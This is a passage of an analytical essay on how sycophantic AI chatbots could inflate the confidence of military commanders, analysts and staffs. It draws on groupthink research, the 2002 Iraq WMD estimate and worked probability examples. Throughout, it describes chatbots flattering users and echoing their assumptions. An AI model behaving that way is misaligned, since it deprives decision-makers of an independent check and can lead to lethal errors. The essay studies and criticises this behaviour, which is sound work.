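Tolcott and colleagues' procedure would suit a direct test of how chatbots affect analysts' confidence. Researchers could give all the analysts the same balanced batches of evidence and randomly assign them to work with no chatbot, an ordinary one or a more sycophantic one. They could also vary whether the chatbot was told which route the analyst favoured. Because the evidence would be the same, any difference in confidence between the groups would come from the chatbot.

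### Kwik's case against digital yes-men

Kwik (2025), in *Digital Yes-Men*, expects sycophancy in military decision-support AI to aggravate users' existing biases in the short term and to lead military organisations to trust their AI too much in the long term. Kwik, a researcher in international law, presents these claims as theory.

The Asser Institute, where he works, illustrates the danger with a hypothetical officer who asks an AI about a military target. The AI tells the officer that there are no civilians there, when a family has just moved in to shelter from bombing. The same false answer could have causes other than sycophancy. An AI working from drone footage taken before the family arrived would tell every officer that the building was empty. The error would be sycophantic only if the answer depended on what the officer seemed to want, for example if "Confirm that the target is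 clear" and "Is anyone sheltering there?" produced different answers from the same footage.

The studies of analysts support part of Kwik's short-term claim by showing that analysts already have a bias that AI could aggravate. The experiments with civilians show that supportive chatbots can make people more confident in their initial position. They do not establish that an ordinary chatbot would have this effect on an analyst.

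The long-term claim is harder to assess because the experiments on sycophancy lasted from a few minutes to three weeks. But overtrust could develop in a simple way. Suppose a commander's judgments are right 80 times out of 100. An AI that always agrees with him will also be right 80 times, and so will an independent AI with 80% accuracy. If the military scores each AI by how often it was right, the two will look equally good.

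The two AIs differ in the 20 cases where the commander was wrong. If the independent AI's mistakes are unrelated to his, it will be right in 16 of those cases, while the AI that agrees with him will be right in none. An organisation could therefore come to trust a sycophantic system because of the commander's own record. To notice the problem, the organisation would have to look separately at the cases he got wrong, which may be the ones he least wants to revisit.

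In the economic experiment, extra sycophancy did not improve people's ratings of the chatbot, which is slight evidence against Kwik's prediction. But the participants were judging brief conversations, not a system with a long record of apparent success.

### The PLA Daily warning

In June 2026, the Chinese military's newspaper, *PLA Daily*, called AI sycophancy a "severe threat" to military operations. According to Liu's summary in *China's military warned against 'dangers of AI sycophancy' on the battlefield*, the newspaper argued that models learn from human feedback to cater to users' preferences. They may therefore reinforce a commander's prejudices, distort assessments to justify a choice he has already made and ignore the alternatives. The newspaper argued that this would make miscalculation, losses and collateral damage more likely as armies use AI for command, intelligence assessment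 and wargaming.

The newspaper also predicted that people would check AI outputs less, according to AGC Communication News' *CINA. Allarmi sulla IA Sicofante in teatro di combattimento*, an Italian account that draws on the Times of India. It warned that sycophancy could quietly erode a commander's independent judgment and strategic resolve.

The claim about how models learn has good support, but the later steps in the argument are less certain. The reported argument for a danger to commanders is based on how developers train models and includes no experiment or battlefield incident showing that the harm has occurred.

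The prediction about resolve is also odd, because the experiments suggest that agreement usually makes people more determined. A commander whose AI keeps agreeing with him should be less likely to waver. He might lose his nerve later, when events contradict him and he has no alternative plan, but that is a different problem from a gradual loss of resolve.

The claim that military sycophancy is far more dangerous than the everyday kind is plausible if it refers to the consequences. A mistaken belief about the enemy can get many people killed, while someone who misjudges a quarrel usually just fails to apologize. But we can't infer from the severity of the consequences how often the AI will mislead a commander or how far it will shift his judgment.

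### The Iran war as evidence

Srivatsan (2026), a retired Indian naval commander, uses the term "algorithmic doctrinal reinforcement" for a cycle in which military AI confirms what an organisation already believes. *Algorithmic Doctrinal Reinforcement* argues that this cycle was already at work in the 2026 war between Iran and the United States and Israel.

The cycle begins when planners build their assumptions into a system, for example that an adversary will behave as it has before. The system learns from historical data that reflect the same assumptions. It can still generate surprising scenarios, but it gives them low confidence scores, and they end up in annexes that commanders don't read. Commanders under pressure accept outputs that fit existing doctrine because they only have to justify departing from it. Each acceptance strengthens the original assumptions. Srivatsan argues that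 sycophancy speeds this up, because the AI also adjusts its output to what the commander wants.

Most of this cycle could happen without sycophancy. A system that learned from the same history as the commander would make the same predictions as he does, even if he never told it his opinion. Its agreement would be weak evidence, just as the chatbot's was when it had learned from the same press commentary as the analyst. Making the model less agreeable would not solve this problem.

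Srivatsan offers four cases from the war, and three of them don't depend on what any commander believed:

- He attributes a deadly strike on a primary school in Minab to satellite imagery from before the building's conversion from a Revolutionary Guard complex. If so, the fault lay in old data.
- He states that AI systems suggested about 42 targets an hour to US Central Command, which turned human review into a formality. That is one target every 86 seconds, although the time available for each depends on how many people shared the work, which he does not give. Approving targets without proper scrutiny would be automation bias.
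- He argues that the AI considered it unlikely that Iran would close the Strait of Hormuz, because Iran had relied on proxies and avoided such direct economic pressure between 2015 and 2024. A model that expects the future to resemble the past will make this mistake for any user.

He calls the remaining case a sycophancy failure. US and Israeli plans underestimated Iran's willingness to attack the Gulf's economic infrastructure, which he blames on decision-support tools "aligned with commander preferences". He writes that these tools favoured scenarios of contained escalation and marked the alternatives as low confidence.

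His only citation for this case is a blog post from the Cato Institute, a think tank, about the war's strategic failure. He doesn't quote any planning document, prompt or AI response. The failure he describes could have come from the historical data alone, as in the Hormuz case. To show sycophancy, he would need evidence that the same system ranked the scenarios differently for a planner who expected Iran to escalate.

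A low probability is also not necessarily a mistake just because the event happened. If a well-calibrated system gives 10% to each of ten events, one should occur on average. Srivatsan would need a longer record of the system's forecasts to show that it was badly calibrated. His point about what commanders saw is more convincing. If the system had worked out a scenario in which Iran closed the strait, but the briefing left it out, the commander had no chance to judge whether a small risk of such a serious event deserved a contingency plan.

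That would be an omission like those in the number puzzle. But Srivatsan's article supports the claim that a military can receive a narrow set of options more strongly than the claim that sycophancy narrowed it.

### What officials and researchers told Defense One

Defense One's March 2026 article lists sycophancy among several worries about how AI affects judgment. Admiral Pierre Vandier, the NATO commander responsible for the alliance's transformation, said that people who use AI more will use their brains differently, and that they must remain able to criticise what it shows them. He gave this as his own view and cited no study.

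A former senior US military official said that about two weeks into a conflict, forces have worked through their prepared list of targets and commanders start demanding new ones quickly. He suspected that the rush to deploy AI had left no time for measures to keep its users sharp. Such pressure makes hasty checking more likely, but it isn't evidence that the AI agrees with whoever is asking.

The article cites research on three different effects. A paper from the Air Force Research Laboratory warns that language models make people's thinking more alike. Researchers at Wharton found that people rely on an AI's judgment even when they know it is wrong, which they call "cognitive surrender". Batista and Griffiths studied the third effect with a number puzzle.

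These effects can oppose each other. If ten analysts hold different views, a model that makes people think alike would bring their views closer together, while a sycophantic model would make each analyst more confident in their own. Cognitive surrender can combine with sycophancy if an analyst accepts the model's judgment without checking it and that judgment only repeats her first guess.

The number puzzle experiment suggests that the false confidence came from the examples the chatbot selected, although Defense One attributes it to the way language models speak to users.

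Morteza Dehghani, a computer scientist who helped write the Air Force paper, has a different concern. He thinks the orderly, step-by-step reasoning of language models may discourage experienced analysts from using the intuition that helps them spot rare exceptions. That may be true, but the analysts in the 1989 experiment became overconfident without AI. Intuition can alert an analyst to something unusual, but it can also lead her to dismiss a report that contradicts her view as a trick. Whether AI improves her judgment depends partly on which of these effects it discourages.

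The other officials in the article raised concerns other than sycophancy. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, feared dependence on a single supplier whose developers might tamper with the model. An Anthropic official worried mainly that the company had not validated its model for compiling target lists. Anthropic had no way of knowing how the military was using its tools and learned of their role in the Venezuela raid only afterwards. A developer that doesn't know how its model is being used can't check whether the model changes its assessment to suit a planner.

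### Are commanders more exposed than analysts?

Crispin Burke, a retired US Army helicopter pilot writing in Small Wars Journal, argues that senior leaders are especially vulnerable to AI that agrees with them. He writes that they are often lonely and that subordinates become less honest with them as they rise in rank. Burke calls the chatbot a personal "yes man" that is always available, receives only the leader's account of a dispute and agrees with it.

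He quotes Major General Hank Taylor, the top US Army officer in Korea, who told a convention that he and "Chat" had become "really close". Taylor said he used the technology to predict supply shortages and for personal decisions, and encouraged his subordinates to do the same. This shows that at least one general consults a chatbot about more than routine paperwork, but not that the chatbot has made his decisions worse.

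Burke's best evidence that leaders are different is an Army War College study, which found that senior Army leaders tend to be less willing than the general population to seek out other viewpoints and debate people who disagree with them. He also cites early research finding that senior executives at private companies use AI far more than junior employees do. If both findings apply to generals who use chatbots, the people most exposed to an agreeable chatbot would also be among the least likely to ask it for opposing views. But neither finding shows how commanders respond when a chatbot agrees with them.

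In tests by Cheng and colleagues, models sided with about half of the people whom a forum had judged to be in the wrong, so Burke exaggerates when he writes that chatbots will always take the user's side. A sycophantic chatbot may be no more agreeable than subordinates who already tell a commander what he wants to hear, but it could do more harm than they do if he takes its agreement for an outside opinion.

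### Does the human's final authority help?

Chinese military writing usually answers worries about AI by insisting that a human commander makes the final decision. PLA Daily's *作战指挥素养何以应对算法挑战* (2026), an article on command skills and algorithms, argues that human wisdom is irreplaceable in war because people understand complex situations, make value judgments and bear the ultimate responsibility. It credits algorithms with fast calculation and pattern recognition.

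War on the Rocks' *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That* found that the newspaper's articles explicitly giving the commander final authority over AI-enabled operations rose from 45 in 2018 to 153 in 2025. Its articles about AI rose from 967 to 2,513, so the number promising commanders final authority grew only somewhat faster than AI coverage overall. The counts come from keyword searches of what the newspaper publishes and don't measure how officers make decisions.

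Final authority lets a commander reject an AI's bad decision, but it protects him much less against sycophancy. If the AI repeats his own assumptions, he loses an independent check without realising it, even though he still has full authority. He may even feel that he has exercised his judgment carefully, because he consulted the AI and its answer matched his view.

This is a particular problem for an army that hopes AI will make up for its officers' lack of experience. UDN's *軍事AI實戰／共軍無人戰力 有產業規模優勢*, a Taiwanese news report, cites a Georgetown University study of more than 9,000 PLA procurement requests, which suggests that decision-support tools could compensate for officers having less combat experience than their Western counterparts. It also quotes Chieh Chung, a Taiwanese defence analyst, who says that the PLA tested a command tool based on a language model at battalion level in early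 2026, and that a mature version could serve as an AI chief of staff. An inexperienced battalion commander might learn a great deal from a system that pointed out what he had missed, but if it adopted his assumptions, its recommendations would reflect his own inexperience.

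## Staffs and assessment teams

An analyst's draft usually passes through a section chief, planners and a briefer before it reaches the commander. If a chatbot encouraged an error in the draft, any of them could catch it. But if they consult chatbots too, they could also pass the error on with added confidence.

One person's false confidence could become a whole staff's, but nobody seems to have measured this process from start to finish. The table lists each step and the evidence for it.

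| Step | Status | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| A supportive AI makes a person surer of an initial leaning | Measured | Experiments with members of the public |
| Group members mostly discuss what they all already know | Measured | Experiments without AI |
| Drafters build on earlier judgments and drop the doubts attached to them | Documented, not measured | Two inquiries into a US estimate from 2002, before chatbots of this kind existed |
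| People who use an AI repeatedly pick up its errors | Measured | Experiments with simple AI systems and one person at a time |
| Readers count several AI checks as separate confirmations | Inferred | No direct test |
| The whole staff becomes surer than its evidence justifies | Inferred | No direct test |

### Groupthink and its critics

The psychologist Irving Janis introduced the idea of groupthink in the 1970s, based largely on case studies of American foreign policy. One was the Kennedy administration's decision to back the invasion of Cuba at the Bay of Pigs in 1961, which failed within days. Janis argued that close-knit groups are especially prone to groupthink under stress and when the leader has already shown what he wants. Members of these groups explain away warnings and put pressure on anyone who dissents.

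In *The Case for Engineering an AI Partner for Intellectual Honesty* (Small Wars Journal, 2026), Forrest Woolley and Richard McConnell of the US Army Command and General Staff College warn that people and AI could reinforce each other's biases. They offer historical examples but no data on AI.

Janis's theory of groupthink is famous, but its experimental support is weak. He started with decisions that had turned out badly, so his cases can't show how often equally close-knit groups decide well. Management researchers Sally Fuller and Ramon Aldag object that the theory is too deterministic and that its popularity has narrowed research on how groups solve problems.

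The claim that cohesion does harm is especially doubtful. In *Group composition and decision making*, Gruenfeld, Mannix and Neale asked three-person groups to identify the right suspect from a set of clues. Groups of strangers did best when everyone had all the clues, but groups in which at least two members knew each other did best when each member held some clues that nobody else had. In that case, the groups with familiar members pooled their information, while the strangers tended to combine the opinions they had already formed.

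Members of a military staff usually know each other, so familiarity might help them in the same way. But a short experiment can't reproduce the loyalties and career worries of people who work together for years, so these results don't refute Janis either.

### What groups talk about

A group can also go wrong without any pressure to agree. Stasser and Titus (1985), in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, had groups choose between candidates in a simulated political caucus. Each member read descriptions that left out part of the information and made the best candidate look worse than he was. Between them, the members had everything they needed to choose correctly. Open Textbooks for Hong Kong illustrates the design with two candidates:

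| Who knows the fact | For candidate A | For candidate B |
|---|---|---|
| All three members | a1 | b1, b2 and b3 |
| Only X | a2 | none |
| Only Y | a3 | none |
| Only Z | a4 | none |

Together, the group's three members know four facts in favour of A and three in favour of B. But each member knows all three facts for B and only two of the four for A, so they all arrive preferring B. Psychologists call this a hidden profile.

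Collins reports in *Group deliberation* that groups chose the best candidate 83% of the time when every member had all the information. Groups rarely chose the best candidate when the members' own information pointed to a weaker one.

Stasser and Titus proposed two reasons why discussion might fail to correct the members' first impressions. People tend to mention facts that support what they already prefer, and facts that everyone knows have more chances to come up. If each member has a 40% chance of mentioning any fact they know (an invented figure), a fact that all three know comes up 78% of the time (1 − 0.6³), compared with 40% for a fact that only one knows. Even if nobody favours their own side, the group hears an average of 2.4 facts for B and 2.0 for A, although its members together know more facts for A.

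*Information Sampling* (2006) describes this as a consistent finding in later research. It matters because repeating shared facts does little to improve a decision. In Winquist and Larson's *Information pooling* (1998), three-person groups tried to identify which of two professors had been nominated for a teaching award. The groups spent more of their discussion on shared information, but only the amount of unshared information they discussed affected the quality of their decisions.

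People also think highly of their own group's judgments. Collins cites a 1989 study by Sniezek and Henry in which 98% of participants believed that their group's judgments were in the top half for accuracy.

Suppose that X, Y and Z each consult an agreeable chatbot before they meet. Each says they prefer B, and each chatbot supports that choice. X's chatbot can't supply a3 or a4, because X doesn't know them and they aren't public. The three would probably arrive more confident in the wrong candidate and with less reason to mention the facts that each of them alone knows. This is an inference from experiments on individuals using AI and on groups working without it.

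### The 2002 estimate on Iraqi weapons

In October 2002, US intelligence agencies issued a National Intelligence Estimate, their most authoritative kind of joint judgment. It stated that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme. After the invasion, investigators found no evidence of a revived nuclear programme, no biological weapons stockpiles and no substantial chemical ones.

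Two inquiries traced the error through the agencies. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence published its *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* in 2004, and the WMD Commission, a presidential commission led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb, published its *Case Study* in 2005. Both worked with hindsight, which makes mistakes look more obvious than they were, but they also had access to thousands of pages of the original intelligence.

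The analysts' initial hypothesis that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction was sensible, because Iraq had used chemical weapons, had hidden a large nuclear programme before the 1991 Gulf War and had lied to inspectors. The WMD Commission concluded that analysts gradually came to presume the hypothesis was true, until they required proof that Iraq did not have the weapons. They took missing evidence as a sign that Iraq was skilfully hiding them.

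The presumption also affected what information analysts received. The people who ran human sources were instructed to find out where the weapons were, on the assumption that they existed. Analysts and collectors tended to assume that a source who denied the programmes existed was lying or didn't know. In 2002, the agencies more than doubled their satellite coverage of suspected weapons sites, but the analysts did not realise how much it had grown. They saw more activity in the pictures and concluded that Iraq was doing more, when much of the increase may have come from taking more pictures.

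#### Drafting

A senator requested the estimate on 9 September. The officers in charge circulated a draft on 23 September and had the final version approved and printed on 1 October, although such estimates typically take three to six months. To save time, they started with language from earlier papers.

Those papers contained judgments that rested on other judgments, a practice both inquiries call "layering". The estimate stated that Iraq had renewed production of chemical weapons and might have as much as 500 tonnes of chemical agent, much of it added in the past year. According to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, this rested largely on an assessment that Iraq had been moving chemical weapons between sites in the spring. That assessment rested largely on the presence of a particular type of tanker truck.

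If each of three such steps is 70% likely to be right when the earlier ones are, the chance that all three are right is only 34% (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7). A reader who sees only the last step may think the conclusion is 70% likely. The conclusion could still be true for some other reason, but the chain is weak support for it.

Confidence also spread from one subject to another. A senior chemical weapons analyst told the WMD Commission that he and his colleagues had been coming to think Iraq did not have much of a chemical weapons programme. Then a source code-named Curveball gave a fabricated account of mobile biological weapons factories, and the analysts reasoned that a country hiding biological weapons was probably hiding chemical ones too.

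#### Coordination

The agencies discussed the draft in one all-day meeting. Nobody sent it to outside experts for review. The vice chairman of the council that produced it later told Senate staff that the experts would have been an "amen chorus", because nobody held a different view.

Agencies did disagree sharply about some aluminium tubes that Iraq had tried to buy. The CIA and most other agencies believed the tubes were for centrifuges that enrich uranium. Their analysts concentrated on whether the tubes could be used that way, and set aside evidence that they matched the size and material of Iraq's conventional rockets. A chatbot that confirmed the tubes could be used in centrifuges would have been right but misleading, just as true examples in the number puzzle kept people believing in the wrong rule.

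The Department of Energy, which had the nuclear experts, didn't think the tubes were for centrifuges. But based on other purchases and activity, it agreed that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme. The CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency said they would not have reached that conclusion without the tubes. If the Energy Department was right about the tubes and the CIA was right that the other evidence was not enough, the conclusion was unsupported. The estimate's phrase "most agencies" hid this problem by showing how many agencies agreed but not that their reasons conflicted.

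#### Briefing

Senior officials had also been reading short daily reports on the subject. The WMD Commission found that the reports seldom conveyed how uncertain the judgments were, and that a steady run of them could seem like mounting evidence even when they all came from one source. If an official asked a follow-up question, the answer often went out as another report. One person's interest could therefore make a topic look more important to everyone else.

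George Tenet, who headed the CIA and advised the president on intelligence, told the Senate committee that he had not known of the dispute over the tubes until the agencies drafted the estimate in September 2002. The agencies had been arguing about the tubes since the spring of 2001.

#### Was it groupthink?

The Senate committee called the failure groupthink and cited Janis. Analysts did examine few alternatives and explain away contrary evidence, and their agencies never used the "red teams" and devil's advocates they had for challenging assumptions. But Janis described small, close-knit groups whose members suppress their doubts, while these analysts worked in separate agencies, some of which put their disagreements in writing. The WMD Commission described most analysts as thinking the same thing, which can happen without social pressure if they all start from the same history.

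The Iraq case is also an imperfect comparison with sycophancy. Woolley and McConnell write that a policy decision turned intelligence on Iraq into a means of justifying that decision, but neither inquiry found evidence that political pressure had changed the analysts' judgments. The case is therefore better evidence of how a shared assumption gains authority as it moves through an organisation than of what happens when an adviser tries to please. The assumption gained that authority without AI, so investigators of a future failure should not assume that a chatbot caused it just because the staff used one.

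### Three reports of agreement

Suppose the analyst watching the two brigades writes that they are probably on exercise. She asks a chatbot whether her reasoning is sound and gets a yes. Her section chief pastes the draft into the same chatbot, asks whether he can endorse it and also gets a yes. A planning officer asks it whether the conclusion fits the army's usual training calendar and gets the same answer. All three tell the commander that they checked the assessment with AI.

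The commander starts at even odds on whether the assessment is right. He believes the chatbot answers yes 90% of the time when an assessment is right and 30% of the time when it is wrong. He might have based this on trials in which nobody told the chatbot what answer they expected. Each yes has a likelihood ratio of 3, so three of them raise the odds to 27 to 1, a probability of about 96%.

The chatbot actually agrees with 80% of wrong assessments, because the drafts show what their writers think. The real likelihood ratio is therefore 90/80, or 1.125. (All these figures are invented.) If the three answers are independent, they raise the odds from even to only about 1.42 to 1 (1.125³). If all three people gave the same model the same framing, the second and third answers add no further evidence.

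| Reports of agreement | Confidence the commander thinks he is entitled to | Justified if the checks are independent | Justified if they repeat one check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 53% | 53% |
| 2 | 90% | 56% | 53% |
| 3 | 96% | 59% | 53% |

He thinks a wrong assessment would get three yeses less than 3% of the time. The true figure is 51% if the checks are independent and 80% if the second and third only repeat the first. To justify 96% confidence, he would need 28 independent yeses from this chatbot.

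Most of his mistake comes from overrating the chatbot, but a better model would not remove the problem of repetition. Even if the chatbot did say yes to only 30% of wrong assessments, three copies of one answer would justify 75% confidence, not 96%.

A "no" would tell him more than a "yes". The chatbot says no to 10% of right assessments and 20% of wrong ones, so one no should lower his confidence from 50% to 33%. Three independent checks of a wrong assessment produce at least one no 49% of the time, while one check repeated three times produces a no only 20% of the time. The staff could therefore gain something by asking separately, in different words and without revealing the draft's conclusion, provided that they also report the answers they didn't like. (They would get some false alarms too, since a right assessment would draw at least one no 27% of the time.)

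The arithmetic is certain, but its application to real staffs is an inference. A commander may treat the second and third checks as routine and give them little weight. But the WMD Commission's findings on the daily reports make it plausible that a commander would mistake the checks for independent ones, since CIA reports often gave analysts no way to tell whether several accounts came from one source or several. The note "Checked with AI" gives even less information about independence, unless the staff also records which model they used and what they told it.

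### Picking up an AI's errors

Staff who use the same system every day might also start making its mistakes themselves. Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, studied this in tasks very different from intelligence work. They showed 50 people a series of 12-face groups, each for half a second, and asked whether the faces were on average more sad or more happy. Exactly half the groups were sadder, but people answered "more sad" 53% of the time. An image-recognition model trained on their answers said "more sad" 65% of the time.

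The model exaggerated the bias because people's answers were inconsistent. When a model can't find a reliable pattern in its training examples, it can do best by giving the more common answer. In one test, the researchers labelled the faces at random, marking 53% "more sad", and the resulting model classified every group as sad. When they used accurate labels with the same small slant, the model's bias stayed at 3%.

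That result is worrying for intelligence work, where analysts often never learn whether an assessment was right. If an organisation trained a model on ambiguous troop movements that its analysts had labelled "exercise" slightly more often than "attack", the model might classify nearly all such movements as exercises. This is an inference, and a different kind of model might behave differently.

Another 50 people then judged 300 groups of faces alongside the biased model. Each time, they gave their own answer, then saw the model's and could change theirs. The share of their initial answers that were "more sad" rose from 51% in the first block to 61% in the last. People who saw other people's answers instead of the model's showed no significant increase.

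The label "AI" contributed to the effect. When people saw human answers labeled as an AI's, the share of their own judgments that were "more sad" rose from 49% to about 55%. It rose by a similar amount when they saw the AI's answers labeled as a person's.

The experiment also measured how agreement affected whether people changed their answers, with a comparison that the studies of doctors lacked. People changed their answer 33% of the time when the AI disagreed and 0.3% of the time when it agreed. In a separate experiment, people who saw nobody else's answer changed theirs about 4% of the time. Agreement therefore prevented most of the few changes people would have made on their own. People changed their answer about as rarely when another person agreed with them (0.2%), so the effect is not unique to AI.

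In another task, people estimated what percentage of moving dots were travelling to the right. An accurate algorithm reduced the average error in their own estimates from 15.0 to 13.5 percentage points, while a biased one shifted their estimates in the direction of its bias. People thought the accurate algorithm had influenced them more, although the measured influence of the two was equal. If staff are similarly unaware of how a system has affected their judgment, asking them about it won't reveal much.

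These systems gave the same answer whatever the person believed, so they weren't sycophantic, and they pushed everyone in the same direction. Glickman and Sharot tested individuals on quick judgments with little at stake, and didn't test groups or chatbots. Their results are most relevant to a staff that shares one flawed model, because people who have all learned the same error can't find it by comparing their judgments.

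### When every draft reads alike

Language models may also make a staff's reasoning more uniform, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory paper that Defense One covered. Co-author Morteza Dehghani adds that a model removes signs of who wrote a text, which readers use to judge it. A section chief may know that one analyst is cautious and another is quick to predict an attack. If a chatbot has rewritten both drafts, the chief may no longer be able to tell that the cautious analyst is worried, or that two similar paragraphs came from one model rather than from two people who reached the same view.

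*The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (2025) notes that developers increasingly train new models on text written by older ones, which could make the narrowing worse. It also says that much about the effect is still unknown. Neither work reports an experiment on a military staff.

The CIA already teaches its analysts a uniform style that puts the conclusion first and uses precise, concise language. This has some advantages for busy readers, and it need not make analysts think alike. A greater risk than uniform prose is that analysts ask a model for the argument as well as the wording, and all consider the same two or three explanations.

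### What could stop the error

Agreeable chatbots might preserve dissent. If one officer expects an attack and the others expect an exercise, a chatbot that supports whoever is using it will support her too, and she may speak up when she would otherwise have kept quiet. That could help everyone, because groups whose members disagree share more of the information that only one person has, according to a summary of research from 2004 in PsyBlog's *Why Groups Fail to Share Information Effectively*.

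But this depends on the staff starting with different leanings. Suppose four officers are 70% sure of an exercise and a fifth is 70% sure of an attack, so their average confidence in an exercise is 62%. If chatbots raise everyone's confidence in their own view to 80%, the average rises to 68%, because four officers move toward an exercise and only one moves toward an attack. In a hidden profile, where everyone starts on the same side, there is no dissent to preserve. An ordinary chatbot might also bring the two sides closer, as it did in the economic decisions that Conlon and Schwardmann studied.

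Review by other people may also catch errors. In a hypothetical example, if three reviewers each independently catch 40% of errors, about 22% get through (0.6³). If all three rely on the same model and therefore miss the same errors, 60% get through. Reviewers also need to examine the evidence. CIA training officials told Senate staff that managers edited senior analysts' drafts but often did not examine the substance.

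The Iraq estimate partly supports this hope, because review did turn up better answers. The Air Force doubted that Iraq had built its small drones mainly to spread biological agents. The WMD Commission judged that the dissents from the Air Force, the Energy Department and the State Department's intelligence bureau were at least somewhat closer to the truth than the majority view. But these dissents did not change the estimate's main conclusions, and a chatbot that made the dissenters more confident would not have solved that problem.

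An informative AI could do more good by bringing in evidence that the group has neglected. Winquist and Larson's result suggests that this is what improves decisions. A system with access to every section's reports could tell the analyst about the field hospital behind the brigades, which perhaps only the medical planner has noticed. Secrecy would limit even such a system. Before the Iraq war, the CIA kept some reports about its sources' reliability from analysts at other agencies, and an AI with the same access as those analysts would not have seen them either.

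Woolley and McConnell propose an AI "Chief Skeptic" that makes officials compare rival explanations and state their confidence as a probability. They claim it would have dismantled the case for Iraqi weapons by making officials consider that Saddam Hussein was bluffing. The tool might have helped, since the WMD Commission found that analysts never seriously considered whether he had given up his programmes. But someone who believed Iraq was hiding its weapons well would also have expected to find little evidence, so the lack of evidence would not have shown which explanation was right. The commission favoured more contrarian analysis, but called such mechanisms an incomplete solution at best.

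Researchers have begun to test AI in group decisions, mostly as a participant or helper in the discussion. *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (2025) uses a language model as a facilitator and draws on the hidden-profile design. *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (2026) is about an AI that supports a dissenting minority by making counterarguments or mediating. In *Persuasive and Compliant Tendencies Predict Group Decision-Making in Humans and Language Models* (2026), people and models together play Werewolf, a game in which players debate which of them is a hidden enemy.

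There may be no published experiment yet on a staff whose members each consult an agreeable chatbot in private. The hidden-profile task, in which a group chooses between candidates and some facts are known to only one member, would suit such an experiment. Researchers could give every member a private chatbot and tell only some of the chatbots which candidate their user prefers. They could then count how many of the facts known to only one member come up when the group meets, and how often the group still chooses the wrong candidate.
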